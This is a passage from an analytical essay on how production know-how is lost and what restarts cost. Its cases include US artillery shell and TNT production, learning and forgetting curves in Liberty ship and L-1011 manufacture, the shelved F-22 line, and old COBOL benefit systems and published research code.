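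The contractor was missing milestones within seven months. The Army ordered it to stop work in August 2025 and extended the order until the end of April 2026 while the two sides argued over what to do. According to Altman, Bloomberg reported in June that General Dynamics would spend $200 million of its own money and replace its partner Repkon, the Turkish company that had supplied machinery, with another company. Repkon's equipment had failed to meet the required standards.

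The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers, who should be ready by December 2028. With the 71,000 expected from the three older plants, the total would be 100,000. The Inspector General was not convinced, because the Army had not explained how Mesquite, which had made nothing, would reach 20,000 a month.

Army officials had recommended General Dynamics partly because it had 20 years of experience making 155 mm bodies at Scranton, but that experience turned out to be a poor guide to using the different machines at Mesquite. NNSA had made a similar mistake when it relied on its past success with Fogbank. Unlike in the Fogbank case, nobody had forgotten General Dynamics' old process, which was still running elsewhere. The production knowledge needed at Mesquite had never existed, because nobody had proved that the machines there could make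 M795 bodies to American specifications.

Outsiders cannot check this for individual machines because the Inspector General redacted the technical examples. A skilled operator might conceivably have got better results from Repkon's equipment. But General Dynamics has apparently decided to replace the machines, which suggests it did not think more practice would solve the problem.

### TNT: forty years without a plant

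The United States kept the ability to make shells, but no American factory has produced TNT, an explosive used to fill them, since 1986. TNT is stable enough to melt and pour into a shell, but making it creates highly toxic waste, and the Army found importing it easier.

In 2014 the Army began to replace TNT in its 155 mm shells with IMX-101, a newer explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. It built a $147 million plant in Tennessee to treat the waste from making IMX-101's ingredients, but the plant stood idle because the Army imported the ingredients instead. In July 2023 the Army went back to TNT because it was cheaper. It told Reuters that it could produce 25 per cent more shells with TNT than with IMX-101.

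By then TNT was scarce. In 2021 the United States had begun importing it from a factory at Rubizhne in eastern Ukraine, under a long-term deal worth $188 million. About 500 tons arrived before the war. In 2022 Ukrainian forces destroyed the factory before they retreated, and Russian forces captured the site.

This left the Army largely dependent on Nitro-Chem, a state-owned Polish company with the last TNT plant in Europe or North America. Germany had also closed its last TNT plant in 1990, as had Britain in 2008, although British trade unions warned that the country would lose its ability to make military explosives.

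Nitro-Chem produces about 10,000 tons a year, enough to fill about a million 155 mm shells at roughly 10 kilograms each. The American goal of 100,000 shells a month would alone require 12,000 tons a year. Because Poland had kept one plant running, its allies had a supply in 2022 that they could not have created in time, though it was not enough for all of them.

In November 2024 the Army hired Repkon USA, an American subsidiary of the firm whose machines failed at Mesquite, to design and build a TNT plant at Graham, Kentucky. The Mesquite failure is not reassuring, though it isn't evidence about the company's ability to make explosives. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*, the Army had committed $404 million by June 2026, under a ceiling of $435 million, and completion was due in February 2029. If Repkon USA meets that date, the United States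 will have gone 43 years without making TNT, including seven years of renewed demand.

So far, lost skill cannot explain much of those seven years, because nearly three passed before the Army signed a contract and the rest are for design and construction. Any American who worked in a TNT plant in 1986 is at or near retirement age, so the new staff will probably have to learn from foreigners or from scratch. However, the plant should need only about 50 permanent employees, according to ABC News. Like the laser builders and unlike the Fogbank team, they could in principle visit people who still do the work. The effect of the lost skill will become clear only when the plant starts up.

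### Lost know-how or too little capacity?

The delays have different causes:

| Delay | Main cause | Evidence of lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger missiles | Obsolete parts, time to set up the factory, rocket motors | Some, but thin: retirees trained new staff, and nobody has said how much time that cost |
| Shell bodies at Mesquite | Machine tools | None: the process was new |
| Shell bodies at Scranton | Machine tools | None published |
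| TNT | No domestic plant, a contract signed late | Cannot be judged before the plant opens |
| Propellant | Construction and imported chemicals | None published |

General Dynamics provides the best test of whether lost know-how limited shell production. In March 2026 it met its target at its Wilkes-Barre plant, made less than half its target at Scranton and produced nothing usable at Mesquite. It could not have made 21,000 shell bodies a month at Wilkes-Barre if it had forgotten how to make them. The sites differ mainly in their equipment.

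Output also doubled within about two years, which would have been difficult if the plants had needed to rediscover their process. It stopped growing when further increases required new or upgraded machinery. In a June 2021 briefing, a contractor counted 83 pieces of equipment more than 50 years old at one important metalworking plant and warned that shell output would halve by 2023 without improvements.

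Large delays can also occur without a break in production. Peck (2026), in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*, reports that the contractor delivered only 1.5 per cent of the rounds it had scheduled for 2021 to 2026, although the shell had never been shelved. Anyone who attributes a delay to forgotten skills has to consider how late the same industry can be with a product it is making for the first time.

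Two pieces of evidence suggest that know-how was lost. First, in 2021 inspectors found cracks in some 155 mm shells, and production capacity fell by half for months. Reuters does not give the cause, which could have been worn-out machines or a workforce that had made very few shells a few years earlier and had lost some of its judgement. Second, the Army and its contractor had to look abroad for a new forging line and then chose badly. The United States may have kept the skill of running shell factories but lost the skill of equipping them, much as Y-12 had become worse at construction after 30 years without building a plant. This is a guess, but it would explain what happened at Mesquite better than any shortage of shell makers.

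Low-rate production before the war seems to have preserved workers' knowledge but not the capacity to make many more shells. Military planners had counted on both. A former senior American officer told Reuters that "we took the risk because it was assumed industry could surge". Lord Richards, a former head of the British armed forces, called this a "production gamble".

The Army had specific warnings about its ammunition plants before the war. In 2020 its acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, sent Joseph Amadee, a former food-industry executive, to inspect them. Amadee found that the plant in Tennessee was idle, the shell factory in Pennsylvania was run-down and the propellant project in Virginia was late. Doug Bush, who later held Jette's post, said that such work at least gave the Army a plan to show Congress when the war began. No one could have inspected the Stinger's missing suppliers in this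 way, but Raytheon could have checked which of the missile's parts were still on sale.

Cynthia Cook of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned against judging the earlier decisions too easily, because money for ammunition plants would have had to come from other weapons. Congress also caused some of the funding trouble. According to GAO, the Pentagon has had to work under temporary budgets in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, and these budgets limit increases in munitions production. In November 2026, more than four years after the invasion, GAO warned that the department still had no "overarching plan" linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

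## Ship and aircraft production: how fast skills were lost and what a restart costs

Economists have estimated how fast production skill fades by using some shipyards' and aircraft factories' records of the labour that went into their products. The Stinger restart cannot provide such an estimate because Raytheon never published how many hours its new staff needed to assemble a missile. The estimates for ships and aircraft vary widely. For American shipyards in the Second World War, an early study put the loss at up to a quarter of accumulated experience every month, while a later one found that there may have been none.

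Cost estimators also price breaks in production with a rougher method that uses scores instead of statistics. The F-22 provides a check on both methods, because the US Air Force closed the fighter's production line with a possible restart in mind and later estimated the cost of restarting it.

### The learning curve and the stock of experience

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, traces the learning curve to T. P. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that an aircraft took less labour, material and overhead as the factory built more of them. The usual formula is:

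hours for unit n = a·n^(−b)

Here a is the number of hours the first unit takes, and b sets how quickly the hours per unit fall. Each time n doubles, the hours per unit fall by the same proportion. On an 80 per cent curve, the second unit takes 80 per cent as long as the first and the fourth takes 80 per cent as long as the second, so b is about 0.32.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to describe his result as a learning curve. This caution was sensible because hours per unit fall when workers get better at their jobs, but also when the company buys better machines or simplifies a part, and all of this tends to happen as the number of finished units grows.

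The formula gives old production as much weight as new production. Benkard finds this hard to believe. Boeing built 747s rapidly in the early 1970s, but few of those workers were likely to be there a generation later, so the planes it had built more recently presumably did more for its efficiency. Economists allow for this by replacing the count of units with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

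K_t = δ·K_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

K_t is the stock of experience in month t, q is the month's output, and δ is the retention rate, the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The hours needed for a unit are a·K^(−b). If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula is the ordinary learning curve.

When δ is below 1, a factory that finishes q units every month adds q to its stock of experience and loses the fraction 1−δ of what it had, so the stock levels off at q/(1−δ). This limit equals 25 months of output if δ is 0.96 and four months if δ is 0.75. If the formula is right, a line kept open at a tenth of its normal rate to preserve skills will eventually have only a tenth of its normal experience.

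### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American yards built large numbers of Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels that shared one basic design. The yards opened at different times and their output varied, so researchers could compare the effects of old and recent experience. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) related each yard's output to its labour and past production, and estimated how much that past production still contributed to current output.

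*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that relays figures from César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, reports that shipyards' knowledge faded at 15 to 25 per cent a month. The share retained each month (δ) was therefore between 0.75 and 0.85, and a yard that built nothing for a year would keep between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had been, but once open, they did not appear to benefit from what other yards were learning.

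Losses this fast are surprising, since manual workers such as welders do not forget their trade in a few months. Quick staff turnover could explain some of the loss, but the records were also misleading.

Thompson (1997), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to study Calship, one of the largest yards. The yard's large rise in output per worker was strongly associated with more capital equipment and with lower ship quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew. A later version with the same title, Thompson (2001), confirmed that including the yards' investment changed estimates of learning, and that the yards had sacrificed quality for part of the measured gain.

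Forgetting can erase only the part of a productivity gain that came from workers' learning. If new cranes produced some of the gain, that part would remain after the welders left, unless the owner scrapped the cranes. And if a yard had saved hours by doing worse work, it might take longer after a restart only because it was building sounder ships.

Using archival data, Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting than Argote, Beckman and Epple had reported, and thought that they "may well be zero". The data let him account for changes in what the yards were building, which the earlier work could not do as well. A yard that switches from standard ships to a variant will need more hours per ship for a while, and anyone who treats all the ships as identical will mistake those extra hours for lost knowledge.

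Hidalgo's book gives a different figure for the same research, a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month. Both could be right if Thompson's estimates were small but too imprecise to exclude zero. The essay concludes that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is true at 6 per cent a month, but at 3 per cent it would take almost two years.

### The L-1011 airliner

The L-1011 TriStar provides better evidence because Lockheed recorded the labour that went into each plane and production was uneven. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on them. Military contracts usually keep a factory's output fairly steady, but demand for airliners was volatile in those years, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained direct labour hours from Lockheed, with complete figures for 238 planes.

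Lockheed's first 112 planes followed a steep but ordinary learning curve, with the labour hours per plane falling by about 30 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours began to rise, whereas an ordinary learning curve can only fall or level off. They reached a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980, after output had recovered from a slump.

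Benkard's estimate of δ was complicated by Lockheed's control over how many planes it built. If Lockheed built more when the factory happened to be running well, high output would appear to cause efficiency when the efficiency had actually led to the high output. Benkard therefore relied on changes in output that he could link to outside influences, such as the world economy and the prices of oil and aluminium.

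Benkard's first estimate of δ was 0.952. Letting experience fade removed about three-quarters of the squared error that the ordinary curve had left. But Lockheed had also introduced a new version in 1978, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. When Benkard allowed for experience with one version counting only partly towards the other, he found that about 70 per cent of it carried over, and δ rose to 0.960.

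| Study | Product | Retention rate per month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97 | 48 to 69% |
| Thompson, if forgetting was zero | Liberty ships | 1.00 | 100% |
| Benkard, ignoring the new version | L-1011 | 0.952 | 55% |
| Benkard, allowing for it | L-1011 | 0.960 | 61% |

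The first L-1011-500 took about 25 per cent more labour than another standard plane would have taken. In Benkard's model, switching to this similar aircraft lost as much experience as leaving the line idle for nearly nine months. A company that has to redesign a product during a revival, as Raytheon did with the Stinger, should therefore expect the redesign itself to erase some of its remaining experience.

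Even a loss of 39 per cent a year seems high for one company making one aircraft. A union agreement may partly explain it. The agreement gave Lockheed's senior workers first claim on better jobs and let them displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. Workers could therefore stay at Lockheed but no longer do the jobs they knew. Benkard's δ includes the effects of these job changes, departures and forgetting, and he does not claim to separate them.

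He also mentions that Lockheed twice relocated production of another plane, the P-3 patrol aircraft. The move during production was disastrous for the programme, but the move between two production runs had little effect. Though only an anecdote in a footnote, this suggests that a pause need not ruin a programme, and that disrupting people while they work can do more harm.

### Can these rates predict the cost of a long break?

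The L-1011 estimates seem plausible for a one-year break in production but not for a ten-year one. They imply that a year without production would raise the hours needed for the next plane by about 36 per cent. After ten years, the same formula predicts about 22 times as many hours as before the break. The first L-1011 took only about six times as many hours as the best one, and the formula has the workforce back at that level in less than six years. A team with the drawings and some experience of aircraft would be unlikely to do worse than the people who built the first one.

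The formula fails here because Benkard estimated it from a production line that slowed down but never shut down for years at a time. The fastest losses may well come early, when a company lays off some workers and reassigns the rest, while a core of knowledge may fade slowly or not at all. A single constant rate cannot describe both patterns. An estimate of δ from a working factory is therefore reasonable for a break of a year or two but unreliable for one of twenty years.

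Hours also measure only part of production knowledge, because a learning curve shows how long a workforce takes to make a product and assumes that it can make it. Lockheed became less efficient after 1975 but kept delivering airliners that flew. A learning curve can describe that decline, but it leaves out the worst outcome of a revival, which is being unable to make the product at all, as when Y-12 could not make usable Fogbank in March 2007 however many hours its staff spent.

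### What can look like forgetting

Some economists think that even the L-1011 estimate is too high. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, where they saw how the company made its MD-80 airliner. They studied three other causes of high labour hours:

- Parts shortages, which leave workers waiting or make them install things out of order.
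- Strikes, when supervisors and managers take over work they do not normally do.
- Grounded aircraft, because an airline with a broken plane may demand a part from one that is still on the line.

A model that included these causes closely matched the MD-80's costs, including a rise while the company was increasing its output. The three economists concluded that forgetting did not explain the rise. They then applied the model to the L-1011 and again found a smaller role for forgetting. This result is weaker than the one for the MD-80 because Lockheed's data on parts shortages were not available and they had to use a substitute measure.

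They also compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which they took as a sign that the workers had got a little out of practice but the organisation had forgotten nothing. This is weak evidence about shelving, because a strike lasts weeks or months, the managers stay, and the same workers return to the same jobs. Benkard had also found no lasting effect from the 1977 strike at Lockheed, yet he still needed forgetting to explain why hours were so high three years later.

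Benkard rejects the rival explanations mainly because of timing. Hours per plane peaked when output was high again, but they should have peaked when output was lowest if the cause was idle workers Lockheed had kept on during the slump. Production of the L-1011-500 also became less efficient for about two years after its introduction. If making two versions at once was simply inefficient, hours should have jumped when the new version arrived and then stayed level or fallen. These are good arguments, though parts shortages could have produced some of the same pattern, since suppliers also struggle when orders suddenly recover.

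Staff turnover is harder to classify. When a company replaces experienced workers with recruits, its labor hours rise, which the formula counts as lost experience. Some of that loss is tacit knowledge that left with the veterans. The rest is the ordinary cost of training, which the company would pay even if it had written everything down and every veteran were available to teach. Both affect the company's accounts in the same way, but the distinction matters when deciding whether to spend money on interviews and manuals or on keeping people.

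The type of work seems to matter too. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* examined seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found clear learning but virtually no loss of knowledge. Benkard had noted that the industries where researchers had found forgetting (ships, aircraft and service franchises) all depended on individual workers' skills and had fairly high turnover. Engineers who design buildings may change jobs less often, and their work produces drawings that colleagues can reuse. But the firm never stopped working, so the study doesn't show that it could have closed for ten years without losing knowledge.

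### Anderlohr's method for pricing a break

Cost estimators pricing a production break seldom have monthly data from which to calculate δ. Many use a method that George Anderlohr published in 1969 in *What Production Breaks Cost*. The estimator divides what a workforce has learned into five weighted factors, and someone who knows the plant judges how much of each the break has destroyed. The result is the percentage of learning that the company has lost.

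The weights and losses in this example are invented.

| Factor | What the estimator asks | Weight | Share lost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | How many workers have gone, and how much skill have the others lost? | 30% | 85% | 25.5% |
| Supervision | Are the foremen who knew the job still there? | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Continuity | Are the workstations, lights, bins and parts still laid out as they were? | 20% | 75% | 15% |
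| Methods | Do the work instructions survive, and are they up to date? | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Tooling | Are any special tools worn, missing or scrapped? | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | | 60% |

Suppose that the first unit took 10,000 hours and that the company was on an 80 per cent curve when it stopped after unit 100. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Unit 100 took about 2,270 hours, so the workforce had learned to save about 7,730 hours per unit.
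2. The break destroys 60 per cent of that saving, or about 4,640 hours.
3. Without a break, unit 101 would have taken about 2,260 hours. It now takes about 6,900.
4. On the original curve, 6,900 hours falls between unit 3 and unit 4, so the line is back at about unit 3.

Labour per unit then falls along the old learning curve again from that point. The next 50 units take about 188,000 hours in total, compared with about 106,000 if the line had never stopped. The company has to build almost 100 more units before one takes as little labour as unit 100 did, so it would not get back to that level on an order for only 50.

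Losing 60 per cent of the learning wipes out the benefit of 97 units because most of the saving comes early. The hours drop by 3,600 between the first unit and the fourth, but by less than 600 between the fiftieth and the hundredth. Anderlohr's percentage refers to hours saved, whereas δ refers to the stock of experience, and confusing them leads to large errors. A company that lost 60 per cent of its *experience* would be back at unit 40 and would need only about 3,050 hours for the next unit. Falling back to unit 3 would take about seven years at Benkard's retention rate, if his formula can be extended that far, and one year at the lowest rate for Liberty ships.

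Estimators can also use the method to compare ways of preparing for a break. Suppose the company in the example had preserved its methods and tools perfectly but lost everything else as before. The loss would be 52.5 per cent and the next unit would take about 6,320 hours, which puts the line back at about unit 4. If it had instead kept all its workers and foremen but let the layout, methods and tools deteriorate, the next unit would take about 4,000 hours, which puts the line at about unit 17. Different weights would change these numbers, but if an estimator assumes that most of the learning is in people, storing documents and tools will make little difference to the estimated labour.

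The scores in Anderlohr's method are opinions. Two estimators could look at the same empty factory and differ by 20 points, and a contractor negotiating a price has a reason to choose the higher figure. The method also assumes that people relearn as fast as the first workforce learned. That is probably too pessimistic if some veterans return, because people usually recover a skill faster than beginners acquire it. It may be too optimistic if the design has changed or nobody understands why the old process worked. The method also covers only the cost of extra labour, not obsolete parts, new suppliers or safety approval, which can cost far more.

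### Closing the F-22 line

The F-22 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed assembled at Marietta, Georgia. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates decided to end production at 187 operational aircraft, about half of the 381 the Air Force had wanted. The last one left the factory in December 2011. Congress had banned F-22 exports, so no foreign customer could keep the line going, as one had for the Stinger.

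The Air Force had time to consider its future needs, and it asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its analysis, to study the options. RAND's *Ending F-22A Production* (2010) compared continuing production, keeping the line running at a low rate, and closing it and restarting later. It estimated that 75 more aircraft after a restart would cost about $17 billion, or $227 million each. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) examined ways of storing the equipment and their costs. Even without a restart, the Air Force might need the tools to repair its existing aircraft.

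The Air Force chose to store the F-22 production tools at Sierra Army Depot, in the dry high desert of northern California. In December 2011 Reuters reported that there were more than 30,000 jigs, fixtures and other tools, which Lockheed valued at $2 billion to $3 billion. Staff entered them in a database and packed them into containers. Lockheed also prepared illustrated electronic manuals and filmed workers doing assembly tasks.

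The films were a good idea because a camera also records habits that a worker would not think to mention in an interview, such as wearing gloves to assemble a centrifuge. But a film cannot replace practice, and it shows only what the camera operator chose to film. Nobody has yet had to build an F-22 from this material, so its value is unknown.

The evidence about the tools is conflicting. According to later press reports, staff who needed particular tools for repairs found the containers that should have held them empty. It is unclear how many tools were missing or whether they had only been misplaced. Either would be a failure of record-keeping rather than a loss of tacit knowledge, and someone could have discovered it earlier by opening a sample of the containers. The Air Force later budgeted a fairly small sum to prepare the tools for production, so it must have expected to find most of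 them usable.

### The 2017 estimate

In 2016 members of the House Armed Services Committee, worried about new Russian and Chinese aircraft, asked the Air Force what it would cost to build 194 more F-22s and reach the original goal of 381. The Air Force replied in June 2017 that the additional F-22s would cost about $50 billion and the first would arrive in the mid-to-late 2020s.

| Item | Estimated cost |
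|---|---|
| Refurbishing the production tools | $0.2 billion |
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.8 billion |
| Re-establishing production, requalifying parts and suppliers, and other start-up costs | $3.9 billion |
| **All start-up costs** | **$9.9 billion** |
| Building 194 aircraft | $40.4 billion |
| **Total** | **$50.3 billion** |

Redesign accounts for almost three-fifths of the start-up costs, and the tools for about 2 per cent. The F-22's electronics dated from the 1990s, and the Air Force could not have bought many of the parts again at any price. As with the Stinger, storing the manufacturer's own tools and knowledge could not have solved the worst problem, because suppliers had moved on to other products. The Air Force would also have had to find factory space and hire a new workforce.

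Start-up costs come to about $51 million per aircraft for 194 aircraft, but would have come to more than $130 million if the Air Force had ordered only 75, the number in RAND's study. A small order would have raised the price of each F-1 engine in the same way.

The table does not list the cost of lost know-how separately. Some of it would fall under re-establishing production, which includes training. Most would probably be in the $40.4 billion, because a new workforce would need more hours for each aircraft until it had come down the learning curve. The Air Force expected to pay $206 million to $216 million per aircraft before start-up costs, but that figure also reflects inflation and new electronics, so it does not isolate the cost of lost know-how. An Anderlohr score would have given an estimate, but an unreliable one after such a long gap.

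### What the stored tools were worth

Preserving the tools would probably have made a restart cheaper, perhaps by $2 billion, because the Air Force planned to spend $0.2 billion refurbishing equipment that would have cost $2 billion to $3 billion to replace. That saving was large compared with the cost of storing the tools in desert containers, but it was only about 4 per cent of what the restart would have cost. Having the tools would not have brought the first delivery forward from the mid-to-late 2020s, because redesigning the electronics would have taken years anyway.

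The Air Force could also have prepared for the parts shortage by buying chips in advance or paying to redesign the subsystems while the original engineers were available. Both would have been expensive for an aircraft it did not expect to build again, and the redesigned electronics might have been obsolete by 2017. The Air Force did the cheaper preservation work, and a critic would have to show that these additional measures were worth their cost in 2011.

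F-22 production did not restart because the Air Force did not want it to. The Air Force told Congress that it had no plans to resume production and that the money would be better spent on developing a successor. An F-22 from a restarted line would have entered service about thirty years after the first one flew, and would have faced opponents who had spent that time studying it. There is no evidence that the Air Force thought Lockheed could not build the aircraft. In March 2025 it chose Boeing, which had made the F-22's wings and rear fuselage, to build the successor, the F-47.

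## Software whose authors have left

An organisation that stores a program's code and a computer able to run it could start the program again after thirty years and get the same behaviour, even if nobody there understands how it works. Anyone can copy a program exactly, and the copy doesn't wear out. The code also contains every instruction the computer will follow, whereas a drawing of the F-1 left a great deal to the welder. Software can therefore seem safe from the losses that troubled Y-12 with Fogbank.

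That is good enough only while the program's surroundings and its job stay the same. In practice, the computer breaks, the software the program relies on changes, and somebody eventually wants the program to do something new. The first two problems are mostly like the problem of obsolete parts. The third is harder because somebody has to understand the program well enough to change it.

### Naur's theory of a program

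The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding their theory of the program, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

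A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the code corresponds to which part of the world, can explain why each part was written as it was, and can respond sensibly when somebody asks for a change. For example, if a program that pays unemployment benefits must start paying the self-employed, she can see whether they are enough like seasonal workers, whom the program already handles, or whether they need something new. Naur thought that nobody could write this ability down in full, because people don't recognise such similarities by following rules, just as they don't recognise faces or tunes that way.

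His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and arranged to get group A's annotated code, written design discussions and personal advice. When group B proposed ways of adding the extensions, group A found that several major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. Group B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

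This goes further than the usual complaint that documentation is incomplete, because Group B was highly motivated and had the relevant pages but did not see how they applied to its problem.

Group B finished its compiler with group A's help, and other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without that help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

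Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, so its death shows only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. He considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He preferred that a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought was more likely to succeed and no more expensive.

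Naur expected that programmers would rarely have to revive an entirely dead program, because they would nearly always know something of the original team's theory. He also accepted that a revival might produce a different theory, at a high cost. An organisation reviving a shelved program may not mind the difference if the program does its job. The compiler still worked after people with no guidance from group A took it over, but because they lacked the theory, the program became messier and presumably harder to change each year.

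The evidence is also slight. Naur gives two cases, from his own experience or from people he knew. In the first, group A judged how well group B had understood group A's design, and nobody tested what group B could have learned with another six months and no advice. The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. Programmers who had worked on it full time since the design stage could easily fix faults that the staff at individual sites could not. But several years of full-time practice would give them that advantage whether or not anyone could have written their knowledge down.

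### Programs that strangers took over

Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), recalls that he started in 2021 by translating part of another project, esbuild, into a different programming language, line by line and by hand. Within a year he had built the first version of Bun around this translation. Translating every line is a slow but thorough way to read a program, and he evidently came to understand the code well enough to extend it. Naur's advice to discard the old text would have served him badly. However, esbuild had not been abandoned, so this is weak evidence about code whose authors have left.

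*COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (2018) describes a result closer to what Naur predicted. A company converted an old business application from COBOL, a programming language designed in 1959, to Java. Testing was the most troublesome part. The new version did the same things as the old one, but after eight months in use, the company still had problems adding features, passing on knowledge of the business and recruiting engineers.

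The difficulty of taking over old code depends partly on its size and clarity. Pam Foltz, a retired programmer, told the historian Mar Hicks for *Built to Last* (2020) that almost anyone with a decent grasp of programming could understand a COBOL system somebody else had written decades earlier. Foltz's own code was unusually clear, and a supervisor said she wrote COBOL "like a novel". In Governing's *An Apology to COBOL*, Steve Brothers, whose company sells help with old systems, agrees about small programs but says that when there are millions of lines, nobody even knows where to start looking.

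People new to a program also have an advantage that the Fogbank team lacked. They can change one line, run the program and see what happens, at almost no cost, as many times as they like. This can show them what each part does, but it is much less useful for learning why the part is there. If a benefits program treats people born in one month differently, they can discover the rule by experiment, but not whether it is a mistake or required by law.

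### New Jersey's call for COBOL programmers

The best-known case of software whose authors have left dates from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Government Technology, New Jersey received about 9,000 claims for unemployment insurance in the week that ended on 14 March 2020, then 116,000 the next week and 206,000 the week after. On 4 April the governor, Phil Murphy, complained that the state had systems more than 40 years old and asked how it had come to the point where "we literally needed COBOL programmers". He also appealed for volunteers.

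Scores of programmers offered to help, but Hicks reports that the states blaming COBOL did not accept. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) adds that New Jersey hired no COBOL developers. Governing recounts that state spokespeople later suggested New Jersey already had enough. Larson's WIRED column *Don't Inhale* (2026) still repeats that the governor had run out of COBOL developers.

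The fault seems to have been in a newer part of the system, the Java website where people filed their claims. Citing later investigations, Hicks attributes the errors and slowdowns to this website and says that the COBOL program behind it kept working. In Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*, Bill Hinshaw, who was in contact with the state early in the crisis, says that the mainframe processed every claim that reached it. His account is more believable because he runs a company that supplies COBOL programmers, which gave him a reason to say that New Jersey needed some. But in PBS's *Decades-old unemployment systems can't handle record demand*, he also blames the states for failing to maintain and upgrade their back-end systems, which makes his account somewhat less believable.

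A comparison of all the states is less favorable to the old code. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared states that still used COBOL to pay benefits with the 22 that had replaced it by 2020. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of claims delayed by more than 70 days. During the pandemic, that share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states than in the others, and their residents' card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more than spending elsewhere.

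Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses COBOL as a marker for systems that a state had not modernised. Such systems also tended to have awkward websites, so his results are also consistent with a failure at the front end. States with COBOL were also more likely to be Democratic and more cautious about Covid-19, which would have reduced spending anyway. He adjusts for this with the Republican share of the 2016 vote, but that may not capture the whole difference.

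His best evidence for Naur's view comes from changes to the rules for unemployment benefits. Policymakers wanted benefits to replace a larger share of lost wages, but states would have taken a long time to change their systems. Policymakers instead added a flat $600 a week for everybody, so the median recipient got more in benefits than from their old job. Much of the states' software had paid claims on time for decades, but programmers could not quickly add a new formula to it. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had changed and extended for 50 years.

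It is harder to say how much of this was due to lost knowledge. Wisconsin's problem was largely a shortage of caseworkers. The state rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and expanded the unit that handled them from 16 people to 140. Hicks argues that states had tried to save money by laying off the people who maintained their systems, and that the usual story of programmers retiring with obsolete skills is a convenient fiction.

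The shortage of people who know COBOL is probably less serious than the shortage of people who know a given COBOL program. Colleges and companies still teach the language. Governing cites surveys that put the average age of COBOL programmers at 45 to 55 in 2006 and at 50 in 2020, so younger programmers have been replacing those who leave. But no course teaches them how Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines of code fit together.

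Pennsylvania had tried something like Naur's remedy of starting afresh when it began upgrading its COBOL claims system in 2006. By 2017 the project had cost $350 million, was over budget and was considered a failure, according to WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*. The state then projected that a new attempt would cost another $64 million. One failed government computer project proves little about the merits of starting afresh, but Naur's assurance that it would cost no more than a revival looks optimistic for a system of that size.

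### Rerunning published code

Problems with the software a program depends on are easier to measure than lost understanding of the program itself. Many scientists publish their analyses as Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code, explanations and results. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) searched a large archive of biomedical papers in March 2023 for links to such notebooks and tried to run them automatically. Notebooks usually rely on other people's software, called dependencies, so the computer first had to install those that each notebook's authors had listed.

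| Stage | Notebooks | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 | |
| In the Python language | 22,578 | |
| Had a standard list of dependencies, so tried | 15,817 | 100% |
| Everything on the list installed | 10,388 | 66% |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 | 8% |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 | 6% |

This is a dismal result for code that its authors published so that others could check it. A much smaller study that Samuel and Mietchen describe did little better, reproducing three of 22 notebooks.

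Samuel and Mietchen attribute most of the failures to how authors had documented their dependencies. Over a third of the notebooks they tried failed because a listed dependency would not install. Another 9,185 stopped with an error after every listed dependency had installed. A notebook could fail at that point because it needed software the author forgot to list, or a data file that existed only on her computer.

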